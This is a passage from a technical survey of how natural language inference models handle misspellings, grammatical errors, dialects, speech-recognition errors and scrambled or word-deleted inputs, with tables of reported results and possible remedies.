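The first model kept only 44% of its above-chance performance after one typo. Naik and colleagues blame the word vectors that it and InferSent use. They attribute the resilience of Chen and colleagues' model to its character vectors, which change little when most of a word's letters stay the same.

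However, the last three models in the table also use word vectors, and they lost no more than the character-based one. Naik and colleagues suggest that averaging or summing the vectors dilutes the error. In a ten-word hypothesis, one bad vector is a tenth of the average. InferSent instead keeps the largest value in each position of the vectors, so a single strange word could affect many positions.

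The test doesn't isolate the benefit of reading characters, because Chen and colleagues' model also differs from the others in its attention mechanism. It also combines several networks, which could make it more robust. A fairer comparison would use two copies of the same model, one with the character vectors and one without.

Naik and colleagues also found no significant difference between the effects of typos in function words, like "the", and typos in content words. If typos did harm by hiding meaning, those in function words should matter less, since a reader loses almost nothing when "the" becomes "teh". The result suggests that the unfamiliar word itself affected the models.

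### When many words contain errors

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested a newer model, RoBERTa, on SNLI with ten kinds of letter-level damage. They attacked about 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in each test item. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text was 90.4%. The examples below are new, but seven of the attacks work like this:

| Damage | "running" or "field" becomes | 20% | 50% | 80% |
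|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling by sound | feeld | 87.4% | 84.8% | 82.8% |
| Last letter cut off | runnin | 79.8% | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| Human misspelling | runing | 78.4% | 65.6% | 56.3% |
| Neighbouring keys | runnimg | 76.9% | 60.2% | 44.2% |
| Vowels removed | rnnng | 72.2% | 51.6% | 41.0% |
| Inner letters shuffled | rnunnig | 67.7% | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Look-alike symbols | fıeļd | 53.1% | 35.3% | 34.4% |

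The second row shows the effect of cut-off words, which Pielka and colleagues noticed as a problem in German. Cutting one letter from a fifth of the words lowered RoBERTa's score by over 10 points. At the highest attack level, the model still kept 68% of its above-chance performance, so this is one of the milder attacks. But real cut-off words often lose more than one letter, and Eger and Benz suspect the attack did so little harm because it removed only one.

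The rows also differ in how much they damage the text. The truncation attack always removes one letter, while the keyboard attack replaces more letters within each word as the level rises. Eger and Benz found that accuracy falls roughly in line with the number of changed characters, whatever the attack. At the 80% level, "dogs" could turn into "fpha", which nobody could read, so the drop to 44.2% is weak evidence of over-sensitivity. Eger and Benz chose the attacks partly from psychological research on what people can read, but people might still not give these damaged pairs the original label.

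At the 20% level the text is easier to read, so illegibility is a weaker explanation for some of the results. People can usually read a word if its first and last letters are in place, but RoBERTa scored slightly worse when only the inner letters were shuffled (67.7%) than when all the letters were shuffled (70.4%).

Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, studied the effect of errors at a realistic rate. They compared successive versions of Wikipedia articles to find words that editors had corrected and built a dictionary of errors with their frequencies. They put these errors into XNLI in German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish.

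Language experts thought that damaging more than 5% of the words, or one word in 20, made the text unrealistic and sometimes changed the correct label. At the 5% rate, the score of XLM-R's smaller, base version fell from 76.7% to 74.4%, and that of a multilingual BERT from 70.8% to 68.4%. These drops are much smaller than those in Eger and Benz's mildest setting, which damages about four times as many words. Some of the errors are correctly spelled words used in the wrong place. In Spanish, for example, the most common replacement for "de" ("of") is "del" ("of the").

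### Do large language models still make these mistakes?

LLMs also lose accuracy on misspelled text, though general tests of this don't measure NLI separately. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on questions about general knowledge, science, maths and logic. They altered the questions with typos, missing or extra spaces and similar changes to words. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst of these changes lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model.

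These figures are for the worst change on each benchmark, so they overstate the effect of an ordinary typo. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Human and LLM judges found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked still had all the crucial information, so unreadable questions can't explain the drop in scores.

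It's hard to tell whether the drop would be larger or smaller on NLI than on factual questions. A model can often answer a factual question by recognising the topic, even if one word is damaged. An NLI label may depend on exactly that word, but the model has only three answers to choose from, and the other text may repeat the word correctly.

The effect of misspellings can vary greatly between tasks, so a general typo benchmark can't supply an error rate for NLI. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used a smaller model to find the most important words in Polish texts and then damaged those words. Deleting letters had an attack success rate of about 35% when Llama 3.1 8B rated shop reviews from 1 to 5, but only 3.5% when it judged the sentiment of medical and hotel reviews.

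### Correcting the spelling first

Eger and Benz think that running a spelling corrector before the model reads the text would probably fix many of the errors they found, but they didn't test this. The idea has some support from other tasks, as Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Modelling with Pixels* that models under letter-level attack have typically needed such cleaning to maintain their performance.

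Spelling correctors should work well on typos like "dosg", since "dogs" is only one swap away. Cut-off words are harder. "Runn", cut off from "running", is three letters away from the full word but only one from "run", "runs" and "runny", so a corrector that makes the smallest change will choose the wrong word. A simple corrector also won't change errors that are real words, such as "hogs" or "he", because they are already in its dictionary.

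Using context helps with all of these, but it's risky in NLI if the corrector can see both texts. Suppose the premise has "employe" and the hypothesis has "employer". A corrector that copies the word from the hypothesis makes the two texts more alike, which may push the model towards entailment even if the intended word was "employee".

Correction can also damage clean text, for instance by changing rare names into common words. Suppose a corrector wrongly changes 1% of correct words. An SNLI pair has about 22 words, so it would alter 1 − 0.99²², or about 20%, of clean pairs. Many of these changes would be harmless, but the corrector would be worth using only if it fixed more errors than it introduced.

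### Training on damaged text

Developers can also leave the text as it is and fine-tune the model on damaged examples. Eger and Benz tried this with each kind of damage separately. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy when 50% of the words are attacked. For the last row, they trained on every attack except the one being tested, so each column comes from a different model.

| Damage in training | Clean text | Last letter cut off | Neighbouring keys | Human misspellings |
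|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 72.9% | 60.2% | 65.6% |
| Last letter cut off | 88.9% | 87.5% | 54.3% | 60.1% |
| Neighbouring keys | 89.2% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Human misspellings | 89.1% | 81.8% | 70.7% | 85.5% |
| All except the one tested | 88.7–89.2% | 82.0% | 70.7% | 73.1% |

Training on cut-off words almost solves the problem of cut-off words, but it lowers the score on clean text by 1.5 points and makes the model worse at handling the other two kinds of error. The model may have learned to fill in endings without learning anything about wrong letters. Training on keyboard errors helps with all three kinds and lowers the clean-text score by only about 1.2 points, so it looks like the better choice if a developer has to pick one.

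The last row is probably the most realistic, since developers rarely know in advance which errors users will make. Its gains are about 7 to 10 points, compared with 15 to 23 when the training and test data have the same kind of damage.

Cooper Stickland and colleagues avoided the drop in performance on clean text by training XLM-R on errors before fine-tuning it. The training pairs were sentences before and after a Wikipedia correction, and language learners' sentences with native speakers' corrections. The training makes the vectors of a sentence's two versions more similar to each other than to those of unrelated sentences. They also kept training XLM-R on its usual task of predicting hidden words, in both the original and the corrected text.

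The method raised accuracy on noisy XNLI from 74.4% to 75.1%, recovering less than a third of the accuracy lost to the errors. Accuracy on clean text stayed at about 76.7%. Most of the gain came from training on noisy text, since training without the comparison between versions already reached 74.8%.

### Reading bytes or pixels instead of subwords

A more drastic remedy is to drop the subword vocabulary. *ByT5* (2021) introduced a model that reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. In plain English text each letter is one byte, so "dogs" and "dosg" are the same four units in a different order. The paper compares it on XNLI with mT5, a similar model that uses subwords. Both learned the task from English examples only. On clean text, ByT5-Large scored 79.7% and mT5-Large scored 81.1%. The table shows how many points each lost when both the premise and the hypothesis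 were noisy.

| Noise | mT5, not trained on it | ByT5, not trained on it | mT5, trained on it | ByT5, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters dropped | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |

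ByT5 lost less than mT5 in every case, and much less on random capitals. The first row, which covers dropped characters, is the most relevant to misspelled and cut-off words. Without training on that noise, ByT5 scored 68.3% and mT5 scored 62.8%. With it, they scored 71.5% and 70.9%. Since mT5 starts from a higher clean score, most of the benefit of using bytes disappears if the developer can train on the right kind of error.

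*MANTa* (2022) reports a different pattern for random changes to bytes. The models performed similarly when the noise appeared only in the test. When they were trained on it, ByT5 adapted, while the subword model T5 quickly got worse. Byte-level models cope better with noise in both papers, but the papers differ on whether training on noise widens or narrows the gap.

Some of ByT5's robustness might come from its pretraining data. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) compared ByT5 with another byte-based model on MultiNLI with 10% of the characters dropped. ByT5 lost less accuracy, and the paper points out that ByT5 was pretrained on web pages, which already contain errors. But this can't explain ByT5's lead over mT5, which was pretrained on the same collection of web pages.

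Models may not need byte-level input to be robust. *TokSuite* (2025), a general comparison of tokenisers, found that a byte-level model lost only 4% of its accuracy to English spelling errors. But the most robust tokeniser on average, across several languages and kinds of damage, had an ordinary-sized vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, drawn entirely from English text.

Besides losing 1.4 points of clean accuracy, ByT5 takes much more computing time. "Two dogs are running through a field." is eight tokens for BERT but 37 bytes for ByT5. On XNLI, ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5, depending on the size of the model. NLI is close to the worst case for this slowdown, because the model reads two whole texts to produce a one-digit answer. The difference in accuracy also depends on size. On clean XNLI, the smallest ByT5 beat the smallest mT5 by 1.6 points, while the largest ByT5 scored 1.3 points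 below the largest mT5.

Rust and colleagues built PIXEL, which turns text into an image and processes it in small square patches. A word with one wrong letter still looks much like the original, and a look-alike symbol barely changes the image. They fine-tuned and tested PIXEL and BERT on SNLI, with Eger and Benz's attacks in both the training and test data. Both models got worse, but PIXEL's performance fell less at the higher levels of noise.

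Of the remedies here, PIXEL loses the most accuracy on clean text. It scored 78.1% on the matched genres of MultiNLI, while BERT scored 84.0%, although both were trained on nearly the same text. PIXEL's robustness may also depend on being fine-tuned on the same noise, since even a new font can lower its accuracy.

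## Do grammatical errors change the verdict?

Grammatical errors, unlike most misspellings, usually leave words that the tokeniser knows. In "Two dogs is running through a field", for example, only the combination of words is wrong. Such errors also mislead NLI models. Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, found that random learner errors overturned about 6% to 9% of correct predictions on MultiNLI. Errors that a program chose to mislead the models overturned 21% to 41%, though some of these also changed the sentence's meaning.

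### Putting learners' mistakes into MultiNLI

Yin and colleagues took their errors from NUCLE, a collection of student essays from Singapore in which annotators marked and corrected the mistakes. It has about 59,800 sentences, with errors in around 6% of the words. They chose eight of its 27 error categories, all common and affecting single words. For most of these, they built confusion sets, lists of words that a program may swap for one another. The examples below are new.

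| Error | What the program may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article or determiner | Swaps, adds or drops "a", "an" or "the" | Two dogs are running through field. |
| Preposition | Swaps, adds or drops one of 29 words, such as "in" or "after" | Two dogs are running at a field. |
| Linking word | Swaps, adds or drops words such as "because" or "although" | They ran although they were late. |
| Noun number | Makes a singular plural, or the reverse | Two dog are running through a field. |
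| Subject-verb agreement | Swaps forms such as "run" and "runs" | The dogs runs through a field. |
| Verb form | Changes the tense or form of a verb | Two dogs are ran through a field. |
| Word choice | Uses one of ten synonyms from the dictionary WordNet | Two dogs are operating through a field. |
| Word order | Moves an adverb past its neighbour | Two dogs are running still. |

For articles, prepositions and linking words, the program chooses each swap in proportion to how often the students made it. If they wrote "in" for "on" three times as often as "at" for "on", the program is three times as likely to replace "on" with "in" as with "at".

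In the random setting, the program randomly selects an error type according to its frequency in the essays. It then picks a suitable place in the sentence and selects an incorrect word by weighted random choice.

The other setting searches for the most harmful errors. Greedy search first deletes each word of the hypothesis in turn and records how far the model's probability for the correct label falls. Starting with the word whose deletion matters most, it tries every permitted error there and keeps the one that lowers the probability furthest. It then moves to the next word, and stops when the label changes or it reaches a limit of 15% of the words. Beam search works the same way but keeps the five most promising damaged versions at each step instead of one.

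In both settings, only the hypothesis contains errors. MultiNLI hypotheses average about ten words, so there is room for only one or two errors. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the errors overturned. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the matched and mismatched genres. ELMo is a predecessor of BERT.

| Model | Accuracy on clean pairs (matched) | Random errors | Greedy search | Beam search |
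|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 68.6% | 8.3% / 8.8% | 36.5% / 40.7% | 36.7% / 40.9% |
| ELMo | 74.9% | 7.8% / 7.8% | 29.6% / 32.9% | 29.7% / 33.1% |
| BERT | 83.8% | 6.6% / 7.0% | 28.8% / 32.0% | 29.0% / 32.4% |
| RoBERTa | 87.7% | 5.7% / 5.9% | 20.7% / 21.5% | 20.9% / 21.9% |

Beam search adds almost nothing, probably because one well-placed error is usually enough and there is little to gain from combining several.

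The rates for different models aren't strictly comparable, since each covers only the pairs that model labelled correctly. Yin and colleagues so repeated the comparison on examples that all the models had labelled correctly, and report a similar overall trend. They suspect that RoBERTa is more robust because its pretraining used ten times as much text as BERT's, but they didn't test this, and the two models' training differs in other ways.

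### Average use and the worst case

The random errors altered about 14% of the words, and the searched errors only about 10%. The searched errors still did three to five times as much damage, so which word is wrong matters most.

As with typos, the random rate estimates how often a hypothesis with learner errors loses its correct label, while the searched rate estimates how many hypotheses have at least one spot where an error can make the model mislabel them. For BERT, nearly a third of hypotheses have such a spot, but most learners' errors will miss it. The random rate is therefore more relevant to a school that uses an NLI model to check whether students' answers follow from a textbook, unless the students can try out many wordings on the model.

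Even the random rate may be too high for ordinary learners. The mix of error types is natural, but the 14% density is more than twice the rate in the essays. For BERT, overturning 6.6% of correct predictions lowers accuracy by at most 5.5 points, and by less if some errors turn wrong predictions into correct ones. However, the test leaves out errors in the premise, which a learner who wrote both texts would also make.

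Damage grows almost in proportion to the number of errors. When Yin and colleagues raised the limit on how many words greedy search could change to 45%, it changed just under 20%, and its average success rate was about 70%.

### Does every error preserve the label?

The only MultiNLI attack that Yin and colleagues print has a premise about worthless stock options and the hypothesis "Those shares of stocks will never come back". The program moved one word, giving "never will come back", and the model's label changed. The two versions mean the same thing, so the correct label stayed the same and the model was over-sensitive. But the new sentence is also grammatical, so the attack did not introduce a grammatical error.

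The premise "The train arrived at eleven in the morning" entails the hypothesis "The train arrived before noon". "The train arriving before noon" is bad English, but a reader still knows what it means, and the label is still correct. If the program instead replaces "before" with "after", which is in the same confusion set, the hypothesis contradicts the premise. A model that answers "contradiction" is then right, but the test counts its answer as a failure.

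Tenses and linking words can also change the verdict. "She lived in Madrid until 2010" entails "She lived in Madrid", but not "She lives in Madrid". If a shop closed because its owner was ill, it is wrong to say that it closed although the owner was ill.

The weights should limit this in the random setting, where rare errors are unlikely. They don't help in the search, which considers every swap in the confusion sets, however rarely students make it. Like any worst-case search, it also tends to pick swaps that change the meaning.

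To estimate how often grammatical errors change the correct answer, two of the authors labelled 100 attacked MultiNLI pairs and their originals. One gave both versions the same label in 89% of cases, and the other in 86%. If the remaining eighth or so is typical of successful attacks, about 4 points of BERT's 29% come from errors that changed the correct answer, leaving 25%. However, the sample is small, and the two annotators had designed the attack. Some of the disagreement may also come from inconsistent labelling of difficult pairs.

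In its successful attacks on BERT on the matched genres, greedy search used word choice errors 1,129 times, agreement 538, articles 270, verb form 231, prepositions 178, noun number 128, linking words 70 and word order 62. Yin and colleagues conclude that word choice and agreement errors are the most harmful. But the program can try ten synonyms for a word and only one alternative for a verb's agreement, so word choice has far more chances to succeed. Word choice errors are also the least clearly grammatical. In an attack on another task, the program changed "the most active parts of the animal" to "the most alive parts", which means something different.

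Agreement errors are better evidence, because switching "run" and "runs" almost never changes what follows from a sentence. BERT got about 8,200 of the matched pairs right, so the 538 agreement errors are roughly 6.5 per 100 correct predictions. A few of these attacks also needed a second error. Still, this is fairly good evidence that BERT is over-sensitive to mistakes a reader would ignore.

### Why finding the error doesn't help

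BERT's weakness on agreement is surprising, because its layers contain enough information to find such errors. Yin and colleagues showed this with a probing test, taking 10,000 sentences for each type of error and putting errors into half of them. They froze the encoder (the part of the model that turns text into vectors) and trained a small classifier on one layer at a time to tell correct sentences from damaged ones.

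Averaged over the eight error types, accuracy was 87.8% with BERT's best layers and 90.4% with RoBERTa's, compared with 50% for guessing. It was only about 65% with the vectors that enter the first layer, before any word has affected another. The small classifier also puts a weight on every word. With BERT's best layers, the wrong word had one of the two largest weights 79% of the time, although the training data didn't mark where the errors were.

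The errors that are easiest to detect can still be among the most harmful. A classifier using BERT's layers detects agreement errors with up to 95% accuracy, the highest of any type, yet these errors produced the second-highest number of successful attacks. Word order errors are the hardest to detect, at 74%, and did the least harm.

One likely reason is that the NLI classifier never learns to use this information. The probe's classifier is trained to detect errors, whereas fine-tuning on MultiNLI rewards only the right label and doesn't teach a model to discount a wrong "runs". The probe also used encoders that had not yet been trained on NLI, and that training may weaken the signal.

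Finding an error is also easier than repairing it. "Two dogs is running" is clearly wrong, but the writer may have meant two dogs or one. Attention has also already mixed the wrong word's vector into those of other words by the time a later layer could flag it. Yin and colleagues saw signs of this when they hid one word at a time and had BERT predict it. In a sentence about helping "this group of people", changing "this" to "these" lowered the probability of the correct word "group" by 0.41. The largest effects were usually on words next to the error or grammatically tied to it.

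Finally, a model's top two labels sometimes have nearly equal scores. If it gives entailment 0.45 and neutral 0.43, a grammatical error that shifts the scores even slightly can change the label, whether or not the model represents the error internally.

### Dialects

Many sentences that look like learner errors are correct in a dialect. Speakers of African American English consistently follow rules that allow "She study linguistics" and "We better than before", so these sentences aren't malformed. They can still be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on standard English.

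*VALUE* (2022) describes rules that rewrite standard test sets in this dialect, along with a dictionary of dialect vocabulary. Speakers from Atlanta checked or rewrote 4,419 MultiNLI items. RoBERTa scored 83.6% on standard English and 82.1% on the dialect items. Some of that gap could come from which pairs the speakers covered. But a RoBERTa trained on both varieties scored 83.3% on the same 4,419 items, so at least 1.2 points seem to be due to the dialect. That model scored 83.8% on standard English, so the extra training didn't hurt its performance there.

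The paper also reports how often each feature alone overturned a correct prediction when the program put it into the hypothesis.

| Feature | Example | Predictions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs without endings | She study linguistics. | 2.9% |
| "Done" or "been" for past events | I done wrote it. | 3.1% |
| Dropped auxiliary | We better than before. | 4.2% |
| Dropped "who" or "that" | There are people don't want to go. | 5.9% |
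| Dialect vocabulary | "wit" for "with" | 5.9% |
| Double negative | He don't have no camera. | 6.9% |

The change in the first row is much like an agreement error. Without any search, it overturned 2.9% of predictions, less than half the 6.5% estimated above for BERT. That difference is about what one would expect if most such changes are harmless and a search finds the exceptions. The double negative does more harm. About two thirds of the new mistakes were false contradictions, so the model may be treating each extra "no" as a sign of conflict.

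Larger gaps appear in languages with less training data. In *Lost in Variation?*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2025) asked native speakers to rewrite Basque and Spanish NLI pairs in their own dialects. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on MultiNLI translated into each language, and prompted two LLMs with detailed instructions and an example for each label.

| Model | Basque, standard | Basque, dialect | Spanish, standard | Spanish, dialect |
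|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 75.6% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.0% | 58.1% | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.7% | 49.2% | 77.3% | 75.5% |

Llama lost less than 2 points on Spanish dialects but 11.5 on Basque ones, where it kept only 58% of its above-chance performance. Bengoetxea and colleagues think the amount of Spanish in the models' pretraining explains the difference. The Spanish test was probably also easier, since some of the Spanish speakers struggled to find anything to change in the sentences. The dialect sets are larger than the standard ones because some sentences have several versions, so the pairs don't match one to one.

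### Speech transcripts

Speech recognition rarely misspells words, but it can put in the wrong ones. In *ASR-GLUE* (Feng, Cai and colleagues, 2021), the recogniser turned "Tommy dropped his ice cream" into "Tommy jumped his ice cream".

In one study, six people read out test items from six language tasks, including two entailment sets, RTE and SciTail. The recordings were mixed with background noise at two levels, and both the original and noisy versions were run through a speech recogniser. On RTE, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) was 25% for the original recordings and 47% with the most noise. That is several times the density of errors in the student essays. BERT's score fell on all six tasks, and fell further with more noise.

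People did much better under the same conditions, but they listened to the recordings while BERT read the transcripts. If the recogniser writes "jumped" instead of "dropped", a listener can still hear the right word, but a reader may be unable to recover it. The comparison therefore shows how much a whole speech system loses, but doesn't separate BERT's mistakes from information missing from the transcript.

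### Newer language models

Recent tests of LLMs on imperfect grammar mostly use tasks other than NLI. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that spelling errors in a prompt hurt translation most, while phrasing typical of second-language speakers made no significant difference. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 LLMs writing tasks in English of varying fluency. The models didn't copy misspellings into their answers, but less fluent prompts led to somewhat worse answers. Raising one aspect of fluency by a point on a four-point scale improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. We can't infer much about NLI verdicts from either result, because an NLI label can depend on a single preposition, whereas a writing task leaves a model plenty of room to work around a mistake.

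In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested small LLMs on GLUE, a group of tasks that includes MultiNLI, and on the African American English version of GLUE from *VALUE*. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 68.4% to 56.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 52.9% to 43.2%. These drops are much larger than RoBERTa's, but they are averages over several tasks, and the two versions don't contain exactly the same tasks. After further training, Qwen scored slightly higher on the dialect version (65.6%) than on the standard one (64.0%). Qwen's original 12-point gap therefore can't safely be taken as the effect of dialect on NLI.

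### Correcting the grammar or changing the model

As with misspellings, one remedy is to correct the text first. Feng and colleagues ran the closest test of this on entailment, though they used speech transcripts rather than learners' writing. They trained two correctors, including the grammar-correction model GECToR, on recogniser output paired with the true text. They also trained BERT on text with recognition errors. These methods helped in most cases, but BERT still did far worse than the human listeners.

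A corrector should handle learners' agreement errors well, since they are common and harmful and usually have an obvious fix. It can't do much about the wrong preposition in "The train arrived after noon" because the sentence is grammatical. It would also leave "never will come back" unchanged, although that word order was enough to change a label.

Like spelling correction, rewriting can harm clean text. Romanou and colleagues had an LLM paraphrase clean test questions without changing their meaning. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points on average and GPT-5's by 5.7. A corrector that makes a few small edits should do less harm than a full paraphrase.

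In *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) changed the tokeniser instead. Their method, BITE, splits an inflected word into its base form and a symbol for its grammatical form, so "took" becomes "take" plus a past-tense marker. If a learner writes "taked" or "taking" where "took" belongs, the model should still get "take", and only the marker changes.

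The test used an attack that searches for harmful changes to word endings and other inflections. The table shows BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI. "Trained on attacks" means the model had one extra round of training with attacked examples. For a fair comparison, the model in the last row had an extra round on clean text.

| Version of BERT | Clean, matched | Attacked, matched | Attacked, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
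| Ordinary tokeniser | 83.4% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| BITE | 83.0% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary tokeniser, trained on attacks | 83.9% | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| BITE, extra clean training | 82.2% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

Changing only the inflections of words lowers the ordinary BERT's score by almost 25 points. Training on attacked examples removes this loss completely in the genres BERT was trained on, but BERT still loses about 8 points in the others. BITE works equally well in both and needs no attacked examples, but it lowers the score on clean text from the training genres by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Some of the 25-point drop may be legitimate, since changing "lived" to "lives" can change the correct label. BITE keeps the tense as a separate symbol, so the model can still tell the two words apart, but the test doesn't measure whether it does so when the label depends on the tense.

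## Why do models still answer when words are scrambled or missing?

An NLI model often keeps its answer after someone shuffles every word in both sentences, even though one wrong verb ending can change the answer. The main reason seems to be that the remaining words still hint at the label, often because of how people wrote the datasets. Models may also partly work out the original sentence, which would make some of these answers reasonable. There is little evidence that they have memorised the test items.

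### Scrambling every word

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 scrambled versions of each pair in SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI. No word in the premise or hypothesis stayed in its original position. They left out pairs too short to have 100 different versions, which removed about a third of the MultiNLI pairs. RoBERTa still answered entailment for one pair when the hypothesis read "bars restaurants are There and to close boats" and the premise was just as jumbled.

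The model "accepts" a scrambled version if it gives that version the original pair's correct label. Sinha and colleagues count these successes in several ways, which they call permutation acceptance. Here is an invented example with four pairs and five scrambled versions of each.

| Pair | Model correct in normal order? | Scrambled versions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| B | Yes | 3 of 5 |
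| C | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| D | No | 2 of 5 |

The model's normal accuracy is 75%. Its maximum acceptance, the share of pairs with at least one accepted version, is 100%. But it labels only 11 of the 20 scrambled versions correctly, an accuracy of 55%.

These are the results for RoBERTa on the matched genres of MultiNLI:

| Measure | RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in normal order | 90.6% |
| Pairs with at least one accepted version | 98.7% |
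| Pairs with more than a third of versions accepted | 79.4% |
| Average share of versions accepted, for pairs it originally got right | 70.7% |
| Average share of versions accepted, for pairs it originally got wrong | 38.3% |

The 98.7% is the share of pairs that RoBERTa labels correctly in at least one of 100 scrambled versions, so it doesn't mean that scrambling makes the model more accurate. Only someone who already knows the correct label can pick out the successful version. A program that chose labels at random would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically 100%, so it would beat RoBERTa on this measure. Sinha and colleagues note that the figure approaches 100% as the number of versions grows.

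The average shares are more informative. Weighting them by the number of pairs gives an accuracy of about 67% on a randomly scrambled pair. That is far below 90.6% but keeps about 59% of RoBERTa's above-chance accuracy.

A model that ignored word order completely would correctly label every scrambled version of the pairs it got right and no scrambled version of the pairs it got wrong. RoBERTa correctly labelled 70.7% of the scrambled versions of pairs it got right and 38.3% of those it got wrong, so word order does affect its answers. InferSent, an older model, came closer to ignoring order, correctly labelling 84.2% of the scrambled versions of pairs it got right. On the first round of ANLI, which RoBERTa had not trained on, RoBERTa's figure for such pairs was only 39.2%, little better than chance. Results on a Chinese NLI dataset were similar to those on MultiNLI.

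When RoBERTa and the two other pretrained models labelled a scrambled pair correctly, they were usually very confident, more so than the older networks. If they had just been guessing, the probability of each label would have been closer to a third.

Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 scrambled MultiNLI pairs to two NLI experts, who labelled 58% and 38% correctly. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because the researchers had selected versions it got right, so its average of 70.7% is a fairer comparison. On pairs that RoBERTa had got right before scrambling, the experts scored 65% and 41%, give or take about 10 points. The better expert was therefore not clearly worse than RoBERTa, though the selection may have made the experts' pairs easier than randomly scrambled ones.

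### Inputs without meaning

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested nine ways of making a text meaningless. They measured how often RoBERTa's answer stayed the same, whether or not the original answer was correct. The table shows the MultiNLI results for seven of the nine. A word counts as important here if it has a large influence on the model's output.

| Change to one of the two texts | Answer stays the same |
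|---|---|
| Words shuffled | 79.4% |
| Words sorted alphabetically | 79.1% |
| Words in reverse order | 76.9% |
| Less important half of the words deleted | 69.4% |
| Less important half replaced with random words | 63.0% |
| Rewritten by a crude translation program | 57.0% |
| Less important half replaced with an important word | 49.7% |

The other two changes copy words between the premise and the hypothesis. When the hypothesis was the premise's words in alphabetical order, RoBERTa predicted entailment 90.5% of the time.

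RoBERTa's average confidence in its answers was 94.6% across all nine changes, compared with 98.3% on normal text. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard calibration methods, which are meant to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, but none made the model much more likely to change its answer. A larger RoBERTa did slightly worse than the smaller one, keeping 73.5% of its answers on average instead of 71.7%.

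Crowdworkers found about 95% of the reordered texts incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the unaltered ones. Other workers tried to reconstruct the altered texts and label the pairs. They labeled 35% correctly, barely above chance, but they also labeled only 77% of the unaltered pairs correctly. Their task was probably harder than the experts', since some of the changes delete or replace half the words, while scrambling keeps them all.

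### Removing every noun

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) used a program to label each word in MultiNLI's premises and hypotheses by word class, such as noun or verb, and deleted every word of one class. They then tested a BERT model trained on normal text.

| Words missing from the test pairs | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| Conjunctions | 82.8% |
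| Determiners, such as "the" | 79.3% |
| Adjectives | 74.6% |
| Verbs | 74.0% |
| Adverbs | 72.4% |
| Nouns | 69.8% |
| All except nouns and verbs | 52.9% |

Some of BERT's correct answers make sense even with the nouns removed. One premise became "To be sure, not all are" and its hypothesis "Every single is a". BERT answered contradiction, and a reader could reasonably do the same, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the nouns were. But BERT also gave the correct label, entailment, to the premise "The, or Where the?" with the hypothesis "The of saving", where the remaining words give a reader no basis for choosing a label.

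Removing adverbs did nearly as much damage as removing nouns, although the test pairs contained more than four times as many nouns. This is probably because the program labels "not" and "never" as adverbs.

Talman and colleagues got very different results on ANLI. When nouns were removed, a large RoBERTa model's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first round and from 44.4% to 32.4%, about chance, on the third. With the words shuffled, its accuracy was between 34% and 36% on all three rounds. They conclude that ANLI tests understanding better than MultiNLI does, because ANLI's labels are harder to guess from damaged text.

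Training on damaged text gives further evidence that MultiNLI can be solved without full sentences. A BERT model trained only on pairs with the nouns removed scored 80.7% on normal pairs, 3 points below the usual model. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on scrambled pairs, and it still reached 87.7% on normal ones. These models had already learned grammar and word order from ordinary text in pretraining, but they evidently didn't need well-formed examples to learn the NLI task.

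A follow-up paper, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022), repeated the removals on eight language tasks. With nouns removed, RoBERTa's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%, since words like "awful" remained. Its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 64 to 18, where 0 is chance. How much performance a model keeps therefore depends heavily on which words the task requires.

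### Labels that can be guessed from the hypothesis

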